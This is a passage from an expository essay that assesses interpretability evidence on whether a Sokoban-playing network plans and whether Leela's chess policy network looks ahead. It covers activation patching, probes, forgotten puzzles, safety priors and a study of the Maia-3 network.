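The labels are approximate too. When the researchers predicted each channel from the current board and the future moves, the average correlation with the real activations was 0.66 for the box channels and 0.48 for the combined ones. They regard these as lower bounds, since yes-or-no features can't capture how a plan develops or which alternatives the network evaluated. The clear pattern in the extension kernels is an average over many kernels, most of which don't match it exactly.

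The explanation is fairly faithful, because interventions support each main part and the weights show how the parts connect. The evidence is weaker for pruning in the short-term channels than for the storage of plans.

It also does well on uniqueness. Reading a channel directly leaves little room for the flexible translation that can fit almost any algorithm to a network. The researchers also found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, but they did not test a detailed rival algorithm against their own.

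Coverage is harder to judge. The researchers labelled 75 of the 96 channels, but they tested the parts separately and didn't turn the whole account into a program to see how many of the network's moves it predicts.

The account is very compact because a few rules apply to every square and all four directions. It is also compact because it leaves out the irregularities in individual kernels, and we don't know how much longer including them would make it.

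A Sokoban player can follow the explanation and use it to work out what the network will do in a new situation, as the experiment with the two partial paths shows. This makes the explanation easier to understand than most explanations of networks, although nobody has tested how well people who learn it can predict the network's moves.

### Why this network was easier to explain

The Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights, compared with roughly 100 million in the Leela network. About 0.8 million of the Sokoban network's weights are in the layer that turns the final activations into a move, so the part that builds the plans is smaller still. The network is small enough for researchers to look at every channel, which would be much harder in a large model.

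The network's layout probably helped more than its small size, because even tiny networks have given rise to incompatible explanations. After the researchers corrected shifts of a square or two, each channel was a map of the board, and a plan appeared on it as a line. Information also travels mainly one square at a time, which makes the intermediate stages visible, whereas in Leela's network it can move between any two squares in a single layer.

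The layout seems to have helped the network as well as the researchers. Guez and colleagues tried a version with a flat memory that wasn't arranged like the board, and it solved only 74% of the ordinary levels. A simpler flat version didn't improve when they gave it extra time.

Sokoban's rules also suit this design. A push moves a box by one square, the same way everywhere on the board, so a 3 × 3 kernel can represent its effect. In chess, by contrast, pieces move in different ways and over different distances, and an opponent replies to every move. The researchers had a good idea of what to look for, because probes had already revealed the routes. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so we can't say how much each contributed. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that other types of network, or networks for other games, may learn quite different algorithms.

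### Whether the network really plans

The mechanism is easy to describe without the word "planning". Activation spreads across a grid, walls push it back, and the strongest channel determines the move. When Bush and colleagues use phrases like "appears to realize" to say the network has found that a route won't work, they are interpreting the arrows they observe. The network contains only positive and negative values that kernels pass from square to square.

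The mechanism still meets most of a reasonable definition of planning, and it has parts that a lookup table of good moves would lack. Bush and colleagues require a planner to form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on the result. The path channels contain such sequences, sometimes 50 moves ahead, and editing them changes what the player does. The extension kernels represent where a push will move a box, which is a prediction about the game and not just a habit of moving in some direction.

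Evaluation is the requirement the network least clearly meets. The network rejects paths that run into walls, but it doesn't seem to compare the results of paths that succeed. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search, partly because they couldn't find a value for each plan. The 2025 paper shows two competing paths active at once and suggests that the strength of their activations works somewhat like a value.

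That suggestion uses the word "value" loosely. Each step reduces the reward, so a shorter path should have a higher value, yet the network chose the 13-square path over the 7-square one when the activation from the longer path was stronger on arrival. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the activations don't reflect path length. They still present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and say that it has a learned value function. The experiments support the narrower claim that the network builds a route before following it and changes the route when it meets an obstacle. "Planning" is a fair name for that if it doesn't imply that the network compares complete plans and picks the best.

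## A chess network said to look ahead

Researchers have found evidence that the policy network of the chess engine Leela sometimes computes later moves before it chooses the present one, but nobody has traced its choices to its weights in the detail achieved for the Sokoban network. The statement "Leela picks its move by looking ahead" is plainly true of the full engine, which builds a search tree, but it is a much stronger claim about the policy network. In many difficult positions, the policy network represents later moves and its scores depend on them, but in thousands of others it plays a different move from the one its look-ahead supports.

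### Choosing puzzles that need look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning first move and a known best line for both sides. They count each player's move separately, so in the knight puzzle the knight's move to g6 is the first move, Black's capture is the second, and the rook's mate on h4 is the third.

A network could solve many puzzles with rules of thumb. To remove these, the researchers discarded any puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves. They also required the large network to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was nearly forced. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

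This selection makes look-ahead easier to find, but it leaves out ordinary positions and every puzzle that the large network gets wrong. It also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there. A puzzle that the small network gets wrong may not require look-ahead, because a network with about 100 million weights has room for many more patterns.

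### The square where the rook will land

Activation patching requires a second version of each position, so the researchers added or removed a pawn, or moved another piece. They looked for changes that made the large network stop choosing the right move but hardly affected the small one. In the knight puzzle, the change was on h6. They then patched activations from the changed position into the run on the original position, one square and one layer at a time.

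In the early layers, the changed square mattered most, as expected, since the two inputs differed only there. In the late layers, the first move's target square (g6 in the knight puzzle) mattered most, because the policy head uses that square's vector to score the move. In the middle layers, the third move's target square (h4) mattered most.

The researchers measured these effects in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

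### Heads that carry information between squares

Information about the rook on h4 has to reach g6 or the knight's starting square to affect the knight move's score. When Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. Its attention pattern has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square.

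Setting that single entry to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, zeroing the single entry changed the log odds by less than 1.5, so the network probably has other routes for the same information.

Other heads have attention patterns that follow the moves of a particular piece. The researchers identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, out of 360. They suspected that the network uses these heads to compute what a piece could do from its future square. To test this, they took puzzles that continue beyond the third move and blocked information leaving the third move's target square only in the heads for the piece that would land there. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking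 the heads for other pieces had little effect.

This experiment is especially hard to explain without look-ahead. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads that lead out of the rook's target square already affect the network's choice, even though the rook isn't there yet.

### Reading the third move from the activations

The researchers also trained a probe to predict the third move. The probe scores each pair of squares by multiplying their vectors together with learned weights. Given the first move's target square, it picks the most likely target for the third move, then the square that the piece will come from. It was correct on up to 92% of puzzles outside its training set. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

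A probe alone doesn't show that the network uses this information, but the patching and ablation experiments do. The probe's 92% accuracy was measured only on puzzles that have one clear line and that the network solves, so it may not hold for chess positions in general.

Jenner and colleagues say they don't have a precise description of how the look-ahead works and studied only a single line of play in each puzzle. Their results were weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares. In those puzzles, the single entry in L12H12 mattered less than the other 4,095 combined.

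### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's target square often affected the network's choice. The seventh move's target square (the solver's fourth move) had a small effect, and a probe could predict that move only slightly better than in a random network. "Up to seven moves ahead" is therefore an outer limit, well beyond what the network does reliably.

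Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square, and found large differences between the groups. L12H12 mattered most when the first two moves shared a square and the third went elsewhere, as in the knight puzzle. When all three squares were different, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, mattered more in some longer lines that didn't. The network may have several mechanisms for look-ahead. Some seem reusable, since L12H12 often responded to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurred in the first three moves or later in the line, though a few groups of puzzles did not fit this pattern.

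The probes also predicted the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect. Cruz suggests that the network uses this information indirectly, but it may not use some of it at all.

To test whether the network looks ahead along more than one line, Cruz searched about 4 million puzzles and found only 609 where it gave two first moves at least 30% probability each and predicted a nearly forced continuation after both. Patching the square where the third move of one line would land often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This is good evidence that the network represents both continuations and that each supports its own first move. It doesn't show that the network compares the two lines before scoring them, because softmax raises the other moves' probabilities whenever one move's score falls.

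Cruz acknowledges that these experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. They are evidence that the chess network differs from the simple pattern network in the knight puzzle, which represents no later moves. But a more elaborate pattern network might have learned to mark squares where a rook would give mate, and to raise the score of any sacrifice that opens the way to them. It would use a later move to choose the present one without following the line move by move, which is look-ahead in a modest sense. It might then fail on an unfamiliar tactic that a network with a general procedure would solve.

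### Right answers that the last layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues examined what the network would play if it stopped early. They used the logit lens, which here means setting the contributions of all layers after a chosen one to zero and letting the policy head turn the result into move probabilities. In a tournament between these shortened networks, the rating rose only from 993 to 1117 between layers 5 and 11, then to 2268 over the last three layers.

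The preferred move can change several times across the layers. In one puzzle, the winning knight sacrifice was the top choice at layer 6, with 27%. By layer 9, a queen check that loses the queen had overtaken it. The sacrifice then regained the lead, briefly lost it to a rook move at layer 12, and finished first with 88%.

In other puzzles, which the researchers call forgotten puzzles, the right move ranks first at some layer but not in the final output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They included a forgotten puzzle only if the network could finish the winning line, meaning that it gave more than 50% probability to each of the solver's later moves once the right first move was on the board.

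Sacrifices appeared in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and 45.6% of the puzzles ended in checkmate. About half of those checkmates were mates in two. The network chose a quiet move instead of the solution in 68.3% of cases. Yet in 97.0% of cases, its value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move it chose.

### Whether look-ahead was still working

Perhaps look-ahead failed in these puzzles and the middle layers were right by luck. This is plausible because most of the solutions are checks or captures, and a layer that simply favoured such moves would find many of them.

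Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square was again unusually important in the middle layers. Setting the single entry in L12H12 to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and in 61.6% it had a larger effect than removing all of that head's other entries. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of this gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

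They also looked at forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Removing the single entry cost the right move its first place in 29.9% of these. It stayed first in the other 70.1%, either because look-ahead information arrived by another route or because something else, such as a general preference for checks, also favoured it.

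The researchers conclude that look-ahead operates normally in forgotten puzzles. The results show that it was running and that it supported the right move in many of them, but not that it was responsible for every right answer the last layers discarded.

### A mate in two that the network missed

In one forgotten mate in two, the network's final probability for the right move was 5.8%. When Sandmann and colleagues set the single entry in L12H12 to zero, that probability fell to 1.0%. The log odds fell by 1.79, so the entry had multiplied the right move's odds by about six.

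The right move's probability was as high as 5.8% partly because information about where the third move would land reached the first move's target square and raised the first move's score. Without that information, the network would have given the right move almost no probability.

It does not explain why the network played a different move. Suppose the network gave its preferred move a probability of 60% (an invented number). That move's score would then exceed the right move's by ln(60/5.8), or about 2.3. If the entry affects only the right move's score, it explains why the right move did not lose by more. Removing it would raise the preferred move's probability only from 60% to 63% and leave that move's lead over every other wrong move unchanged.

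In van Fraassen's terms, the experiment lets us answer "why 5.8% rather than 1%?" but not "why that move rather than the mate?" Someone who knew only that Leela picks its move by looking ahead would have wrongly predicted the mate.

The override usually happens very late. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention heads, then fell from first place in the final feed-forward step, which processes each square's vector separately. To explain the move the network played in these puzzles, we would need to know what that step does.

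### Whether a preference for safety causes the override

Sandmann and colleagues propose that the last layers apply safety priors, meaning preferences for safe play that are useful in most games but wrong in these puzzles. They measured such preferences with the scores that Stockfish 8 gives to things like king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated

preference = Σ p(m) × (score after m − score before m)

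where p(m) is the probability that the layer's policy gives to move m. For example, suppose one move lowers the safety of the player's own king by 10 points and another raises it by 20. A policy that gives them 70% and 30% has a preference of −7 + 6 = −1. If a later layer reverses the percentages, the preference rises to −3 + 14 = 11.

The early and middle layers tended to favour threats and attacks on the enemy king. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

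To test whether this shift causes the override, the researchers found the direction in activation space that most increases each preference in ordinary positions, then pushed the activations along or against it. Making the network less responsive to the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best, allowing it to solve 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The researchers had chosen the layer and the strength of the push using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles.

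With the same change, the network solved 519 puzzles in the separate set that it had previously missed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random directions helped much less. This is causal evidence that a bolder network does better on puzzles, and is consistent with safety priors. But extra boldness might help whether or not the network had already found the answer, because puzzle solutions are so often sacrifices and checks.

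The change solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the separate set and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These percentages and the total of 519 new solutions imply that the set contained about 450 forgotten puzzles and 690 that no layer had solved. Nearly half of the new solutions, about 236, therefore came from puzzles with no earlier answer to restore. The higher success rate on forgotten puzzles favours the researchers' account, although the network may already have been closer to solving those puzzles.

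Sandmann and colleagues state that they don't know how the network implements the safety priors, and that Stockfish's scores are only substitutes for what the network actually represents. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but ran the causal experiments on only one.

### What training would have rewarded

A network might also miss these moves because its training target was wrong. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used for self-play training on every forgotten puzzle. The right move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have pushed the network towards the solution.

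Positions where a preference for safety is harmful most likely never came up in training. A preference that reduced the network's errors in ordinary games could then have carried over to them. This is a reasonable explanation of how training produced the mistake, but the researchers did not track the preference through training to confirm it.

With enough search, the full engine can correct the mistake and solve forgotten puzzles. It needs more search on these puzzles when it uses the final layer's probabilities than when it uses the second-to-last layer's, although the final layer helps on solved puzzles.

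### A more detailed account of a missed mate

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* comes closer to explaining why a network rejects a winning move. It studies BT4, a newer Leela network, and approximates each layer with a large set of simple features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers find which features matter for a move by removing them one at a time and measuring how the move's probability changes.

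In one position, White could mate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture on g7. Removing a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of the mate to 90.6%. Taking the pawn itself off the board raised it to 91.7%.

The paper attributes the mistake to an excessive concern with defence, which resembles the safety priors. The pawn's effect is much clearer than this interpretation of it. Altering the features that supposedly link the pawn to defence changed the move probabilities by only two to four percentage points.

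The features are easier to interpret than individual units. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature or unit responded to the same thing, and the features that replace the feed-forward steps averaged 4.15 out of 5, compared with 2.05 for units. But the resulting explanation is much longer than "it looks ahead". The 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves overlapped by only 7% on average, so a new position, or even another move in the same position, may need a largely new explanation.

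### Scoring the claim

The table applies the standards from earlier sections to the claim "Leela picks its move by looking ahead", where "Leela" means the policy network.

| Standard | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Partial | Jenner and colleagues lowered the right move's odds by altering information about the third move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the final output can go against that information. |
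| Uniqueness | Not established | The claim does not specify an algorithm, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. |
| Coverage | Low or unknown | The main experiments used 2.5% of a set of puzzles, selected to favour look-ahead. Nobody has measured its role in ordinary positions. |
| Prediction on new positions | Mixed | Probes predicted the third move in 92% of new puzzles that the network solves. In the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the claim predicts the wrong first move. |
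| Compactness | High, but misleading | The claim is one short sentence because it omits how the look-ahead works and what competes with it. |
| Intelligibility | High | Any chess player can understand it, but many would conclude that the network never misses a simple mate. |

The claim does best on the two standards that a false explanation could also meet. Whether it is faithful depends on what "picks its move by" means. The experiments support the claim well if the phrase means that look-ahead affects the scores in some positions, but the forgotten puzzles refute it if the phrase means that look-ahead determines the move.

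### How to reword it

The evidence supports a more careful version:

In difficult tactical positions with one clear winning line, Leela's policy network often represents where its follow-up move in that line will land, and this raises the score of the move that prepares it. Other learned preferences, probably including one for safe play, also affect the scores and can outweigh this effect in the last layers.

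This version states where it applies, so ordinary positions no longer count against its coverage. It describes a move's score, which the patching and ablation experiments tested, rather than whether the move will win. It also doesn't name a search algorithm, because nobody has identified one. The second sentence makes it longer, but without that sentence readers would again expect the network to find every mate in two.

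The new wording also gives better predictions about interventions. Removing information about the third move should usually lower the score of the right first move, whether or not the network plays that move. If most new puzzles of the same kind showed no such drop, we should reject the claim.

The reworded claim still doesn't let us predict which puzzles the network will forget. Knowing that the solution is a sacrifice helps only a little. In the set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones. But the network solved so many more puzzles than it forgot that these figures imply roughly 2,300 solved sacrifices and 260 forgotten ones, so the best guess for a new sacrifice would still be that the network plays it. The claim is adequate as a partial explanation of a move's score, but explaining which move the network plays also requires an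 account of the competing preferences.

### A network whose playing strength can be adjusted

In another chess network, which parts matter most depends on the playing strength it is set to. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies Maia-3, which imitates human players and takes a playing strength as one of its inputs. Changing this input makes the network play like a stronger or weaker person without changing its weights.

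Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn, measured how much a move's score changed, and averaged the heads' layer numbers, weighting each by the size of the change. If a head in layer 2 has an effect of 0.6 and one in layer 5 has an effect of 0.2, the average is (2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.2)/0.8 = 2.75. If the later head's effect grows to 0.6, the average rises to 3.5, even though the earlier head's effect has not changed.

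Something similar happened in Maia-3. For moves that fork the king and queen, raising the strength from 700 to 2500 moved the average 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper, with the largest shift for knight forks. One head in layer 2 kept a roughly constant effect, while two later heads became four to eight times more influential and came to account for 30% of the total effect for knight forks.

Using deeper layers does not mean the network is looking further ahead, since the shift was about the same for mates in one, two and three, and even the scores for blunders came to depend on deeper heads. Litman mainly tested one network with 23 million weights, and notes that the program used to select positions could be improved. Still, an explanation of how Maia-3 finds knight forks could correctly name the most important heads at a rating of 700 and be wrong about the same network at 2500.
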